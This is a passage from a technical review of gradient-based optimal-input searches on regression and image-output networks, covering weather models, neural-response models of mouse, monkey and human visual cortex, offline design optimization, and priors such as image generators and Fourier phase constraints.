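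$$\frac{(x_1 - x_2 - t)^2}{2\tau^2} + \frac{s^2 + d^2}{2}$$

and ends at $s = t/(1+\tau^2)$ and $d = 0$ from every seed. With $\tau = 0.1$, the result is within 1% of $(t, 0)$. This is an attractor in the full sense, and it comes from a continuous output. It takes both the target and the prior to produce it, as the following searches in the two-pixel model show:

| What the search uses | Seed | Where it ends |
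|---|---|---|
| Target $t = 1$, no prior | $(0, 0)$ | $(0.5, -0.5)$ |
| Target $t = 1$, no prior | $(3, 3)$ | $(3.5, 2.5)$ |
| Target $t = 1$, correct prior | any | $(1, 0)$ |
| No target, correct prior with weight 1 | any | $(1, 0)$ |
| No target, correct prior with weight 0.1 | any | $(10, 0)$ |

With a target alone, the search moves along the filter $(1, -1)$ until the output is right and then stops, so part of any disturbance in the seed remains. With a prior alone, the search finds the right pattern, but the weight on the prior determines its size, so choosing the weight implicitly chooses a target. A signal of strength 10 is ten standard deviations from the average and practically never occurs. For a classifier, Bayes' rule fixes the relative weight, because $\log p(c \mid x)$ and $\log p(x)$ are both logarithms of probabilities. A rainfall rate is not the logarithm of a probability,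 so no rule fixes how much plausibility to give up for more rain.

Bigolin Lanfredi, Schroeder and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial regression training for visualizing the progression of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease*, used target values with chest X-rays. Their regression network estimates the share of a full breath that the patient can exhale in one second, a measure of lung function. A second network, the generator, receives an X-ray and a target value and draws the changes that should move the estimate to the target. They took the targets from the same distribution as the real measurements, because the regression network could learn to output only values in that range.

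Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues expected that a generator trained only to reach a target would change the estimate in trivial ways, "similar to noisy adversarial examples". They therefore also trained the regression network to keep giving the original value for the altered X-ray. As the regression network learned to ignore unrealistic changes, the generator had to make more realistic ones. They also penalized the total change to discourage alterations that had no effect. When they asked for more severe disease, the generator made the diaphragm lower and flatter and parts of the lungs darker, which are signs that radiologists also look for.

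The network in this study outputs a single number, so the effect of a continuous output can be separated from that of an image output. Under these conditions, a continuous output can give readable changes. But the special training shaped the regression network itself, so an ordinary one might behave differently.

Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues also compared their method with one based on classes. On artificial images of squares whose size was the target, their changes correlated with the true ones at 0.853, against 0.780 for the class-based method. On the X-rays the correlations were 0.127 and 0.120, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs. The class-based method could change images in only one direction and used a different training procedure, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the output type. A controlled test would attach a class output and a continuous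 output to the same encoder and run the same search on both.

Weather models show how a target changes the behaviour of the search. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) optimized GraphCast's input for 732 start times, two on each day of 2020. They minimized the forecast error over the following 14 days, so the target was a sequence of maps. The error at day 10 fell by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. Ten times as many steps brought no appreciable further improvement. By contrast, the heat-wave search of Whittaker and Di Luca, which had no target, was still gaining almost 2 °C between 50 and 75 steps.

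### Many inputs for one output

More than one input can lead to the same target. Lin and colleagues studied this with cBottle-video, a generative model that produces 12 weather maps at once, covering 66 hours. They fixed the last map and had the model generate 1,000 possible histories for each of three events, including the 2021 heat wave. This samples from $p(x \mid y = t)$ with a whole image as the target. The height of the 500 hPa pressure surface varied 84% to 89% as much across the first maps of these histories as it does across the last maps of ordinary forecasts, where the first map is fixed.

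Targeting one output pixel instead of a global map with 45 variables should leave even more freedom in the input. The figures may exaggerate the variety, though. Lin and colleagues did not train the model for this use, and they warn that some histories may be physically impossible. For the heat wave, all 1,000 histories began 0.4 to 5.8 K warmer than the real weather and stayed warm instead of heating up as the real air did. A learned prior can therefore bias the histories systematically away from what happened.

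In *On the robustness of AI model forecast skill and initial condition uncertainty*, Miyawaki, Fei and colleagues (2025) ran ensembles of 1,000 forecasts of the heat wave with NeuralGCM. They similarly found that different starting maps could lead to an accurate long-range forecast.

Averaged over the 732 cases, the corrections that Vonich and Hakim found in 2025 strengthened the circulation in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. But adding this average correction to the starting maps lowered the error by only 1% to 2% over 30 days. Most of the benefit came from changes specific to the weather on the day. Each search had its own seed and target, so these results do not show whether different seeds would converge for the same target.

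A small example shows when several patterns arise. Let two independent causes $a$ and $b$ each follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. If the output is $a + b$ and the target is 2, the single most typical input is $(1, 1)$. If the output is the larger of the two, the same target has two equally typical inputs, $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$, and the seed determines which one the search reaches. GREMLIN may resemble the second case, since both lightning and cold, sharp-edged clouds can indicate a strong echo. But a class such as "the larger cause exceeds 2" has the same two most typical inputs, so the difficulty comes from interchangeable causes, not the type of output.

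An image output can even have a dominant pattern of its own. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of all the output pixels with respect to all the input pixels, so that a small change $\delta$ to the input changes the output by about $J\delta$. One can look for the change that grows most:

$$\delta^{*} = \arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert = 1} \lVert J\delta\rVert^2 .$$

Suppose the network triples one pattern and leaves the size of another, unrelated pattern unchanged. Each time a change is multiplied by $J^{\top}J$, the first pattern grows ninefold relative to the second. If random noise contains equal amounts of both, the first pattern is 59,049 times as strong as the second after five multiplications, so almost every seed ends at the first pattern or its negative.

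*Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction* (2025) applied a related method, which needs only forward runs, to Pangu-Weather, another learned weather model. Although the network has no classes, the search started from random noise and found "dynamically meaningful perturbation patterns" that grew from the beginning of the forecast. These patterns depend on the weather they are added to, so they describe the network's behaviour around one input.

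### Right answers for the wrong reasons

In 2025 Vonich and Hakim considered whether their optimized inputs might be a form of adversarial attack. They are not adversarial examples in the strict sense, because they make the output more accurate rather than badly wrong. But a change to the starting maps can improve a forecast by canceling an error that GraphCast makes later, without bringing the maps closer to the real atmosphere.

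Vonich and Hakim give several reasons to doubt that their results are adversarial: they minimized the error instead of maximizing it, the searches all levelled off, and the average correction makes physical sense. The first reason is weak, since an attacker who wants a particular wrong label also minimizes the distance to a target. The average correction is better evidence, although it accounts for little of the improvement.

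A more direct test is to give the optimized maps to a different network. Vonich and Hakim's 2024 study of the heat wave found similar improvements in Pangu-Weather, which suggested that GraphCast's own errors mattered little. Miyawaki and colleagues then ran eight weather models from initial conditions that earlier studies, including Vonich and Hakim's, had found to give good forecasts of the heat wave, and the accuracy varied widely. Over the 732 cases from 2020, the optimized maps lowered GraphCast's error on day 4 by 62% but Pangu-Weather's by only 21%. Some of the gap has causes other than GraphCast's errors, since Pangu-Weather uses only one of GraphCast's two starting times, lacks some of its variables and works on a finer grid.

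Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, used the second network during the search itself. They kept a change to the starting maps only if it improved the forecasts of both networks. If it improved only GraphCast's, they rejected it and made a small correction to GraphCast's weights instead. The following figures are averages over 36 start dates in 2017 and refer to the error in the height of the 500 hPa surface, summed over ten days:

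| Search | Reduction in GraphCast's error | Reduction in Pangu-Weather's error |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that help GraphCast | 79% | 14% |
| Changes that help both networks | 31% | 21% |

When the corrections to GraphCast's weights were also switched on, its improvement returned to 75%. Much of what the unrestricted search added to the input therefore seems to have compensated for errors in GraphCast. The rule also acted as an early stop because it rejected most of the proposed changes, which may explain part of the drop from 79% to 31%. Errors that the two networks share can still pass the test.

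In a separate experiment, Vonich and Hakim changed only GraphCast's weights for each forecast. This lowered the forecast error by 76%, almost as much as the 79% from changing only the starting maps. We therefore can't tell from a close match to the target forecast whether the original maps or the network was wrong.

### Noise with and without an effect

The optimized inputs for GraphCast can also contain fine noise. Unlike the noise in a fooling input for a classifier, which raises the class score, this noise may hardly affect the loss. *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* (2026) found that Pangu-Weather and another model, Aurora, progressively remove noise from their inputs, even when it is strong. If a network removes a noise pattern in its first few steps, the search can add the pattern or leave it in without raising the loss. Vonich and Hakim wrote in 2026 that such changes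 may remain "largely invisible to the loss".

The optimizer may make this worse. Adam divides the step for each value by the recent size of its gradient, so a value with a tiny gradient can still move a long way. Vonich and Hakim added a penalty that compares each grid point with its four neighbours. It subtracts four times the centre from the sum of the neighbours, squares the result, and adds up the squares over all grid points. An isolated spike of height 1 adds 16 to the penalty at its own position and 1 at each neighbour, 20 in total, whereas a steady slope adds nothing. The penalty therefore removes speckle without flattening large weather systems. The network had already left another trace in their 2025 results, where GraphCast's computational mesh was faintly visible in maps of how much the corrections varied.

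Other noise-like changes do affect the output. *Forecasting Fails* (2025) tested FourCastNet, a weather model that is robust to random noise in its starting maps. Optimized changes smaller than the random noise still caused large forecast errors. A penalty that favoured smooth changes made the results more realistic. So a network that outputs images can be vulnerable to adversarial examples in the same way as a classifier, even if it removes random noise.

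If an optimal input for an image-to-image network looks noisy, blurring it and recomputing the output can test whether the noise matters. Vonich and Hakim (2024) removed the small-scale detail from their changes to the input and got similar improvements in the forecast. If GREMLIN's adversarial inputs had still produced a high output after blurring, the noise would have been a by-product of the search, and the coarser pattern beneath it might have been interpretable.

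### Channels with different prices

A photograph's three colour channels are similar, but scientific networks often combine quite different measurements. GREMLIN's lightning channel is the extreme case, because adding lightning is the most efficient way to raise the output near almost any real storm.

Suppose the output is $3\ell + c$, where $\ell$ is the amount of lightning and $c$ is the coldness of the cloud top, both measured in standard deviations. A search that starts from zeros changes $\ell$ and $c$ in the ratio 3 to 1, so lightning makes up 90% of the squared length of the result. If the two have a correlation of 0.8 in the data, the most typical input for a given output has them in the ratio 3.8 to 3.4. The network has the same weights in both cases, but the correct prior adds the cold cloud top that tends to occur with lightning.

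The units of the channels also matter, because a limit on the size of the input restricts some channels more than others depending on their scale. Whittaker and Di Luca had to set the penalty weights by hand. In their 50-step run, the weights were 20 for surface pressure, 200 for temperature and humidity, and 2,000 for the two wind quantities. Different weights would have produced a different mixture of changes.

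This problem comes from the input, so it would also affect a classifier that uses lightning to predict whether a storm is severe. Photo classifiers have a similar problem when the label is easier to predict from a fine texture than from the shape.

### Classes at every pixel

A segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel of an image, so it is a useful test of the conjecture. A search on one of its output pixels should work about as well as on a photo classifier if classes provide attractors, but should fail as it did on GREMLIN if the image output is the obstacle. Ebert-Uphoff and Hilburn mention a network that marks all the places in a satellite image where convection, the rising motion that builds thunderstorms, is occurring. Its input resembles GREMLIN's, so a search on it would be an especially informative comparison. The two-pixel model suggests that the class alone would not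 help much there, because the score of one pixel still has no upper limit and nothing in it favours plausible clouds.

For some image outputs, we may learn little from the optimal input anyway. A super-resolution network sharpens a coarse image, and the brightness of each output pixel depends mainly on the input at the same place. Its optimal input for a bright pixel should be a bright spot, which is correct but adds almost nothing to what we already know. A depth network estimates the distance to the object at each pixel, and an object eight metres away can be a wall, a tree or a person. A target of eight metres therefore has many typical inputs with no recognizable shape in common, however good the prior is.

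This last case comes closest to what Ebert-Uphoff and Hilburn suspected. People usually name classes for things that look alike, so a label such as "starfish" selects a fairly narrow set of images. A value at one output pixel often selects a much more varied set, and the analyst has to choose the value as well. Image outputs can still have attractors, because a target and a prior can create one, and a whole-image objective can have one without a class. But on many image-to-image tasks, the set of inputs behind one output value plausibly has no single dominant pattern. This depends on the data and the chosen objective, and a class like "severe storm", which covers several kinds of weather, can also lack a dominant pattern.

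## Regression models whose optimal inputs were checked against measurements

Neuroscientists train regression networks to predict how strongly a neuron or brain region will respond to an image. If the absence of classes were enough to make optimal inputs adversarial, the optimal inputs for these networks should look adversarial too. The experimenter can also show an optimal input to the animal or person and measure the response, a test that isn't available for a photo classifier. If the input only exploits an error in the network, the real neuron or region should respond less than predicted.

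An image can pass this test without being typical. Suppose a neuron responds to the two-pixel images of the earlier example with exactly $x_1 - x_2$. It responds more strongly to the optimal input $(0.71, -0.71)$ than to the pure signal $(1, 0)$, so the measurement would confirm the prediction, but the image would still show the filter instead of the pattern. The test detects images that produce a strong response only in the model, and a person still has to judge whether an image is readable.

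### Neurons in the mouse visual cortex

Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019), in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, recorded from five awake mice. They chose the primary visual cortex (V1), where visual signals first reach the cortex. Each mouse saw 5,000 different greyscale photographs for half a second each, plus a test set of 100 photographs ten times each, while a microscope recorded the activity of more than 2,000 neurons. Overnight, a network with three convolutional layers learned to predict the responses from the photographs, shrunk to 64 by 36 pixels. For a measured response $r$ and a prediction $\hat r$, training minimized the average of

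$$\hat r - r \log \hat r .$$

The derivative of the error with respect to $\hat r$ is $1 - r/\hat r$, so it is smallest when the prediction equals the measured response. The photographs came from ImageNet, but the network started from random weights and never received their labels, so no part of it had learned to classify images.

Each of these model neurons is similar in form to an output pixel of GREMLIN. The model neurons share their convolutional layers, and the network predicts each neuron's response by taking a weighted sum of the features at one point of the image and passing it through an increasing function. GREMLIN's last layer works in much the same way. The training sets are also similar in size, with 4,477 photographs for the mouse network and 1,798 larger images for GREMLIN. So neither a continuous output at one location nor a training set of a few thousand images is enough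 to make the method fail.

The search started from noise and used regularizers much like those for photo classifiers, with no learned model of natural images. Walker and colleagues blurred the image after every step, reducing the blur as the search went on, and weakened the high frequencies in the gradient. They also trained four copies of the network from different starting weights and followed the average of their gradients. If each gradient is a shared part plus an independent error, averaging four of them halves the typical error, so the result depends less on the quirks of any one copy.

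For a given neuron, searches from different noise seeds ended in much the same shape, so these outputs have attractors even though they are not classes. The images contained sharp corners, checkerboards and curved strokes. Textbooks describe V1 neurons as edge detectors that respond best to a Gabor pattern, a small patch of stripes that fades towards its rim. Many of the optimal inputs looked quite different.

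On the following days Walker and colleagues showed the images to the same neurons, after giving all the synthetic images the same average brightness and contrast. They compared the optimal inputs with several alternatives:

| Alternative image | Neurons tested | Stronger response to the optimal input | Significantly stronger | Significantly weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best input for a linear model | 750 | 569 | 228 | 10 |
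| Best Gabor pattern | 150 | 131 | 93 | 2 |
| Best photograph, cropped | 150 | 114 | 52 | 11 |
| The same photograph, uncropped | 150 | 102 | 62 | 11 |

The researchers chose the cropped photograph by masking 5,000 new photographs to the region that the optimal input occupied, matching their contrast, and picking the one with the highest predicted response. The optimal input usually produced a stronger measured response than this photograph, though the difference was significant for only about a third of the neurons. The comparisons with Gabor patterns and photographs come from a single mouse, and because the choice of photograph relied on the network's predictions, another photograph may have excited the neuron more.

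The best cropped photographs closely resembled the optimal inputs, so the search had found patterns that occur in natural scenes. Such patterns are rare at full strength. On average, the network predicted more than three quarters of the optimal input's response for only 0.04% of the photographs.

Walker and colleagues selected neurons that responded reliably and that both the network and a linear model predicted fairly well. Among these, they preferred neurons for which the network most outperformed the linear model. Because of this selection, the method may work less well on an average neuron.

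They also used each neuron's optimal input as a linear filter to test how well it predicted the neuron's responses to ordinary photographs. The linear model's image predicted them better, although it excited the neuron less. The two images would be the same if the neuron were linear. The optimal input shows what excites these neurons most, but it is a poorer guide to how they weight the parts of an ordinary image.

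Walker and colleagues take the agreement between seeds as a sign that these neurons have few obvious invariances, meaning changes to the image that leave the response the same. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* used the same procedure to look for invariances in mouse V1. It reports that invariance varies between neurons, and that neurons on the receiving end of a connection have more of it than those that send the signal. A single dominant pattern may therefore describe some V1 neurons well and others poorly.

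### Monkey neurons and features borrowed from a classifier

Many models of the brain reuse a photo classifier's features, but a model can also make accurate predictions by learning its own. In *Using deep learning to probe the neural code for images*, Kindel, Christensen and Zylberberg (2019) trained a network on recordings from monkey V1, and it predicted the responses better than the best layer of VGG, an ImageNet classifier. They caution that the images and tuning methods also differed, and that the monkeys were anaesthetized in one case and awake in the other. They then changed a noise image until the network's predicted firing rate for a chosen neuron approached a target value.

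The best-known experiment with borrowed features concerns V4, a middle stage of the visual cortex. In *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) report that their synthetic images predictably raised activity at chosen V4 sites above naturally occurring levels. A site is the signal from one electrode, which may combine several neurons.

*Neural Population Control via Deep ANN Image Synthesis* (2018) reports a smaller version of the experiment in two macaques. Bashivan and colleagues took features from the third convolutional layer of AlexNet, trained on ImageNet classes, and kept its weights fixed. They fitted a mapping from these features to the recorded sites, using responses to 640 images that each showed a computer-generated object in front of an unrelated photograph. For each site they ran 700 steps of gradient ascent from each of five noise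 seeds. The five resulting images looked alike, but images for different sites looked different even when they started from the same noise.

In 41 of the 62 sites with reliable recordings, the synthetic images produced a stronger response than any of the 640 natural-looking ones. This comparison is limited by the size of the natural-looking set, because a larger one would probably contain images that produce stronger responses. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, for example, searched the 1,281,167 photographs of the ImageNet training set for those with the highest and lowest responses in models of V1 and V4 neurons, using predicted rather than measured responses.

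Bashivan and colleagues also tried to activate one site while keeping all the others at the level of their response to noise. In about a third of cases, the search found no image that achieved this even in the model. Under this objective, 19 sites exceeded their natural maximum, compared with 41 without it. In their 2019 paper, they describe the independent control of neighbouring sites as unprecedented but "not yet perfect".

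The V4 experiment is a weaker counterexample to the attractor explanation than the mouse experiment. Its output is continuous, but AlexNet had learned its features by classifying photos. Maximizing a V4 site therefore amounts to maximizing a weighted mixture of hidden units in a photo classifier, and searches on such units already worked. The experiment still bears on Ebert-Uphoff and Hilburn's suspicion, which was about classes at the output, because it shows that a search can work when the output is not a class.

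### Human brain regions compared with one another

In people, researchers mostly have to rely on functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, considered it infeasible to train a deep network from scratch on the amount of fMRI data one can reasonably collect. Instead, they passed two hours of film clips through Inception V3, an ImageNet classifier, and extracted about 78,000 features from 21 of its layers. They then used linear regression with a penalty on large weights to predict each voxel's response from these features.

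They searched for 2,500 steps in Fourier coordinates with random shifts, rotations and scalings. For whole regions the objective was a contrast. Let $f(x)$ be the features of image $x$ and $z_r$ the weights that predict the response of region $r$, rescaled to be comparable across regions. Apart from a constant factor, the search maximized

$$s_r(x) = \Big(z_r - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} z_k\Big)\cdot f(x),$$

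where the sum runs over the five regions in the experiment. The subtraction removes the features that drive all five regions alike.

Maximizing this objective is much like maximizing a class probability. If we treat the five regions as classes with scores $S_k = z_k \cdot f(x)$, the gradient of the softmax probability of class $r$ points along $\nabla S_r - \sum_k P_k \nabla S_k$. When the five probabilities $P_k$ are all 1/5, this is exactly the gradient of $s_r$. The search therefore favours whatever distinguishes one region from the other four. The features also come from a classifier.

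The images fit what is known about the regions. Images for single voxels in face-selective regions contained eyes and mouths, and images for scene-selective voxels contained elements of buildings and streets. Images for voxels in V2, an early visual area, had high-contrast patches in the part of the visual field that each voxel responds to.

Shinkle and Lescroart then showed images for the five regions to people in the scanner. In each of the first two participants, four of the five regions responded more strongly to their own images than to those for the other regions. The difference was significant in three regions for one participant and in one region for the other. They also computed images from the average predictions for four people and showed those images to four other people. The difference was significant in three regions, including the fusiform face area (FFA), which responds more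 to faces than to other objects.

These measurements make it unlikely that the images work only on the model. But the images were compared with ones made for other regions, which doesn't show whether an optimal input excites the FFA more than an ordinary photograph of a face.

### Images from a network trained without classes

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, avoid class-trained features. TRIBE v2 is a network from Meta that predicts fMRI responses at about 20,000 points on the surface of the brain. Its visual features come from V-JEPA 2, which learned from video by predicting its own internal description of the material, without class labels. Bladon and Bent kept both networks fixed and minimized

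$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{v\in R}\hat y_v + \frac{1}{|\bar R|}\sum_{v\in\bar R}\hat y_v + \lambda\lVert S\rVert^2 ,$$

where $\hat y_v$ is the predicted response at point $v$, $R$ is the target region, $\bar R$ is the rest of the cortex and $S$ holds the strengths of the waves that make up the image. Without the second term, the search tends to find images that raise the prediction for many regions at once. The images were greyscale stills with no detail finer than a grid of 64 by 64 pixels allows. The only other restraint was the mild penalty on $S$, so no learned image generator could have supplied the shapes.

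The search started from five seeds for each of seven regions. From V1 to V4, the patterns became larger and more organized, in line with the known order of these areas. Images for MT, a region that responds to motion, showed streaks like those in a long-exposure photograph, although the search could produce only still images. All five images for the FFA contained facial features such as eyes, noses or the outline of a jaw.

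Images that were similar across seeds were not necessarily easy to recognize. The five images for the parahippocampal place area (PPA), which responds to scenes and buildings, were more alike than those for any other region, but they showed only parallel lines, and Bladon and Bent decline to interpret them as scenes. The FFA images were easier to recognize, although the arrangement of the facial features differed from seed to seed.

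Among the FFA images, the one with the highest predicted response was not clearly the most face-like. The clearest face the procedure produced had a lower predicted response than the best of the five, and Bladon and Bent put it in their figure by hand in place of one of the original results. This mismatch is unsurprising, since the objective has no term for how plausible a face is. Bladon and Bent recommend choosing representative images by inspection instead of by predicted response. This gives more readable pictures, but it also lets the expectation of a face influence which image counts as the result. Judges who don't know the target region could reduce this risk.

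The optimized image had a predicted FFA response of 0.339, in units of the usual variation of the signal. A photograph of a face reached 0.080, a line drawing of a face 0.039 and random noise −0.020. Bladon and Bent call the optimized images "adversarial super-stimuli". They tested only one photograph, and others might score higher. They also never showed the images to anyone, so it is unknown whether a real FFA would respond four times as strongly to the optimized image as to the photograph. In mice, real neurons usually did respond more strongly to optimized images than to photographs, but Walker and colleagues had trained their network on the same neurons they later tested.

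A colour version shows how an adversarial component might enter. The search had three times as many values to adjust and reached a predicted response of 0.343. The image was still recognizable as a face, but it was overlaid with a pink and teal tint and a fine texture. Bladon and Bent think the texture contributed to the predicted response by exploiting V-JEPA 2's features. But the colour and greyscale predictions differ by only about 1%, so the texture may have added very little, or it may have replaced part of the response that the face produced in the greyscale image. Blurring the colour image and recomputing the prediction would help to show which. Bladon and Bent warn that anyone who uses such images to infer what a region "really encodes" risks mistaking adversarial features of the two networks for properties of the brain.

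The FFA's response is continuous, but it works much like a class label. Researchers identify the FFA by its preference for faces, so a high value selects a fairly narrow set of images that people have a name for. A defender of the attractor explanation could therefore argue that it covers the face images because the output is effectively a class. The mouse neurons are harder to explain this way. Searches from different seeds agreed and the neurons responded, even though the network had never been trained on categories and no everyday category corresponds to a checkerboard or a curved stroke at one place in the visual field.

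### Varied training data as a rival explanation

The brain models also all learned from varied photographs or films, which could explain their success. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton and colleagues (2020) propose the diversity hypothesis, that a network develops interpretable features if its training data are varied enough. They studied a network that plays CoinRun, a video game in which a character has to dodge enemies and reach a coin, and found feature visualization hard to apply to it. A program generates CoinRun's levels, which provides some variety, and they think their analysis depended on this. As evidence for the hypothesis, they measured how interpretability relates to generalization, which is how well the network plays levels outside its training set.

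Variety might matter because it makes most small visual cues unreliable. If every level had the same background and only the enemy's position changed, a network could detect the enemy by any tiny detail that interrupts the background, and training would give it no reason to respond to the enemy's whole shape. If the backgrounds vary, the shape is one of the few cues that still work.

The CoinRun network had meaningful features despite the difficulty with optimal inputs. Using other techniques, Hilton and colleagues understood the network well enough to edit it so that it no longer reacted to particular hazards. They confirmed the effect by checking which hazards made the edited agent fail. GREMLIN could be a similar case, since other methods found sensible strategies in it too.

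Game-playing networks usually have class-like outputs too, because they score each possible move. But "jump" is not a visual category, and the situations that require a jump may have little in common visually. The attractor explanation could therefore account for the difficulty in CoinRun if it is based on how similar the relevant images are, but not if it is based only on whether the output is a class.

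For photo classifiers, both explanations predict readable optimal inputs. For GREMLIN, both predict hard-to-read ones, because its output is a continuous image and its training scenes were few and mostly stormy. The explanations differ on the mouse network, which had no classes but was trained on varied photographs. The search for its optimal inputs worked, as the diversity hypothesis would predict. The El Niño network's optimal input was also clear, even though monthly maps of sea-surface temperature are much less varied than photographs. This is only modest evidence against the diversity hypothesis, because the network's design explains much of the result.

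### Designs with too high a predicted score

In engineering, an optimal input can be useful even if nobody can recognize anything in it. Suppose a company has measured the quality of many existing designs, such as molecules or machine parts, but can't test new ones while searching for a better one. It trains a regression network to predict a design's quality, then runs gradient ascent on the prediction. This is called offline model-based optimization. Here an adversarial result is a design that has a high predicted score but turns out to be bad.

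Such results are likely even if the network is fairly accurate on average, because the search favors designs whose quality the network overestimates as well as designs that are good. Suppose that the real qualities of 1,000 candidate designs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the network's errors are independent of them and follow the same distribution. The candidate with the highest prediction then has, on average, a predicted quality of about 4.6 and a real quality of about 2.3. Gradient ascent can also move far from the training data, where the errors may be larger. If they are three times as large, the highest prediction rises to about 10.2 on average, while the real quality of that candidate falls to about 1.0.

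The same selection acts on brain models and may be one reason about a third of the V4 sites never exceeded their natural maximum. It also acts on classifiers, where it leads to fooling inputs. Unlike classification, a design problem provides a measurement that exposes the error, and so does showing an image to a neuron.

Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, change the regression network so that it doesn't overestimate designs near, but outside, the training data. During training, they run gradient ascent on the current network to find designs that it rates highly, and then penalize those high ratings. In outline, the training error is

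$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-y)^2\big] + \alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[f(x')\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f(x)\big]\Big),$$

where $x$ is a design from the data, $y$ its measured score, and $x'$ the design that the search reaches from $x$. The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Adversarial training follows a similar plan.

Suppose a straight line is fitted to two designs, at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, with measured scores of 0 and 1. Ordinary training gives a slope of 1 and a prediction of 3 for the untested design at $x = 3$. If the search increases each design's $x$ by 1 and $\alpha = 0.1$, the slope falls to 0.6 and the prediction at $x = 3$ falls to 2, but the line now passes through 0.2 and 0.8 instead of the measured scores. A flexible network has more freedom to stay accurate on the data and lower its predictions only outside them.

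The average prediction error can also be a poor guide to how well a search will go. Given 1,000 designs whose real scores lie between 0 and 40, one network might predict every score 10 too high, which gives a mean squared error of 100. Another might be exact for 999 designs but overestimate a worthless one by 50, which gives a mean squared error of 2.5. A search over these designs would return the best one with the first network and the worthless one with the second, because only the order of the predictions matters. *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) treats the whole problem as one of ranking.

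## Restricting the search to plausible inputs

A search that optimizes only the network's output tends to end at inputs where the network is wrong, as with the engineering designs whose predicted scores were too high. Hand-made regularizers such as blurring and random shifts help but encode only a few general properties of photographs. Researchers have therefore built more specific knowledge of real data into the search. This makes the pictures more plausible, but it also makes it harder to tell how much of a picture comes from the network.

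### Physical limits on a storm

Lagerquist and colleagues start their search from a real storm $X_0$ and add three penalties to the squared gap between the tornado probability $p$ and its target $p^{*}$:

$$J = (p-p^{*})^2 + \lambda_2\lVert X-X_0\rVert^2 + \lambda_m\sum_j \big\lVert\max(X_j^{\min}-X_j,\,0)\big\rVert^2 + \lambda_m\sum_j \big\lVert\max(X_j-X_j^{\max},\,0)\big\rVert^2 .$$

The second term keeps the altered storm $X$ close to the original. The third and fourth are zero while each variable $j$ stays between its minimum and maximum, and grow with the square of its distance outside that range. Lagerquist and colleagues set $\lambda_2 = 1$ and $\lambda_m = 10$. A relative humidity of 110% at one height, written as the fraction 1.1, would then add $10 \times 0.1^2 = 0.1$, a tenth of the first term's maximum.

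The paper doesn't specify whether the search that lowered the average tornado probability of 100 storms from 99.2% to 6.9% used these penalties. The search weakened the core of each storm and strengthened the radar signals around it, so the storms became less isolated. The penalties' effect was most visible in the soundings, which are vertical profiles of the air near the storm. Without the penalties, temperature and dewpoint jumped unrealistically from one height to the next. Lagerquist and colleagues call the constraints promising but "not sufficient".

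The formula suggests why. Most of the limits exclude only impossible values, such as a negative relative humidity or more than 1,000 grams of water vapour per kilogram of air. They also apply to each value separately, so they allow a relative humidity that alternates between 20% and 80% from one height to the next. The distance penalty depends only on the size of the changes, so it penalizes a jagged change as much as a smooth one of the same size. In the two-pixel example, the images $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ are equally far from zero, but $x^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}x$ is 1 for the first and 5 for the second. A penalty based on the covariance of real soundings would discourage jumps in the same way.

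The published pictures are also composites of all 100 altered storms, so noise that differs from storm to storm largely disappears. An individual storm may look less realistic than the composite.

### Searching the codes of an image generator

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, relied on a second network for knowledge of real images. This network, the generator $G$, turns a list of numbers called a code into an image. It had been trained to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from their activations in a hidden layer of CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet. The training objective favored images that matched the pixels and features of the original and that another network could not distinguish from real photographs.

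The search keeps all the weights fixed and changes only the code $y$:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y}\,\big(\Phi_h(G(y)) - \lambda\lVert y\rVert\big),$$

where $\Phi_h$ is the activation of the chosen unit and $\lambda = 0.005$. The gradient runs back from the unit to the image and through the generator to the code. The search can therefore reach only images that the generator can draw.

Some of these images are still poor. Nguyen and colleagues got much better ones when they also kept each number in the code within a range based on the codes of real photographs. Codes from a fully connected layer, which draws on the whole photograph, gave more coherent objects than codes from convolutional layers. The convolutional codes produced images full of repeated fragments, probably because each number controls only a small region and nothing constrains how many objects the whole picture contains.

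The same generator worked well on an AlexNet that recognizes 205 kinds of places. The pictures were worse for GoogLeNet and worse still for ResNet-50, whose architecture differs more from CaffeNet's. Faces also came out badly. Nguyen and colleagues chose the search settings that gave the best-looking pictures and found no correlation between a picture's activation and how recognizable it was.

### Fixing the strength of each wave

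A generator can add content of its own, so Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, looked for a weaker restriction. They found that the Fourier method of Olah and colleagues, applied to a vision transformer, produced images with far more energy in fine detail than photographs have. Each wave in an image has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests lie. Fel and colleagues set the magnitudes $r$ to their averages over ImageNet and searched over the phases $\varphi$ alone:

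$$\varphi^{*} = \arg\max_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[a\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi}))\big)\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the waves back into an image, $a$ is the objective, and $\tau$ adds noise and takes a random crop. Psychological experiments motivated this choice by showing that people recognize objects mainly by phase.

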